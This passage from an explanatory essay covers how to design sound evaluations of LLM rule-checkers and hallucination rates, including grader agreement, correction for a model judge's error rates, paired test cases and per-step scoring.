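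Abstentions can make any hallucination rate look good, since a checker that always returned "undecided" would never hallucinate. A report should therefore give the number of undecided cases next to the number of errors.

The last difficulty is that the results depend on who grades the answers. When a second expert independently graded 48 of the legal answers, the two grades agreed 85% of the time, which is good for such a difficult task but leaves some doubt about small differences. Looser grading can change a result substantially. *LLMpatronous* (Yarra, 2025) tested a model on one app with eight planted flaws. According to the text, the model found about four of them, but a table marks five as at least related to its findings, and the paper also mentions an earlier count of seven.

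A model judge introduces errors that can hide a real improvement. Take the rates from Sinha's test, in which a judge caught 67% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7% of faithful answers. If 10% of answers are hallucinated, the judge will flag 0.10 × 67% + 0.90 × 7% = 13%. If a check then halves the true rate to 5%, the judge will flag 10%. A reduction of one half looks like a reduction of less than a quarter. If the judge's error rates are known, the bank can correct for them:

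true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here (0.13 − 0.07) / (0.67 − 0.07) gives the original 10%. The correction requires knowing the judge's rates on the bank's own cases, so people still have to grade a sample.

### How to design a sound test

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging each important claim by its relation to the authority the model offered, retrieved, left out or showed to be unavailable. To do this for the bank, the testers need to know which rules the checker should have found. Experts would read the whole library and label each test hypothesis with the right verdict, the facts the verdict depends on, and every applicable rule, including exceptions.

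Some cases should come in pairs that differ in one decisive fact, like the faulty and repaired programs that Li and colleagues used. For example, Sam might raise a limit during a declared outage for 12 hours in one hypothesis and 36 hours in the other. A checker that only recognizes the topic would give both hypotheses the same verdict and get one wrong.

Other cases should have no applicable rule, so the right verdict is "undecided". Testers can use hypotheses that the policy doesn't cover. They can also remove the decisive rule from a copy of the library and leave the similar, distracting ones in place, much as Demir did with the holdings.

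The testers would then report a separate score for each step:

| Step | What to measure |
| --- | --- |
| Coverage | Share of realistic hypotheses for which the library has an applicable rule |
| Search | Share of covered cases in which the search returns every applicable rule, and the average number of irrelevant rules |
| Application | Share of right verdicts when the checker receives exactly the applicable rules and the true facts |
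| Verdict | False hypotheses accepted, true ones rejected and undecided cases, with the whole system running |
| Support | Share of right verdicts for which the cited rule and evidence justify the result |

A single final score can't replace these. For example, PropertyGPT found 26 of 37 known flaws, but we can't tell from that total alone which step missed the other 11.

To measure what the rules contribute, the testers should run the same model on the same hypotheses three times, with the same option to abstain: without rules, with the rules that the search returns, and with exactly the right rules. Suppose the model reaches the right verdict in 70%, 75% and 90% of covered cases, respectively. The right rules improve accuracy by 20 percentage points, but the rules from the search improve it by only 5, so the bank should improve the search before it buys a better model.

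The test also has to include enough false hypotheses. If a check catches 61 of 100, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With 400 false hypotheses and the same catch rate, it is about 5 points, which is still too wide to detect a small improvement reliably.

Finally, the bank should choose the cases and scoring rules before it sees any results, and keep a copy of the library as it was during the test. Ovcharov couldn't rerun the first evaluation because a routine update had overwritten the early database.
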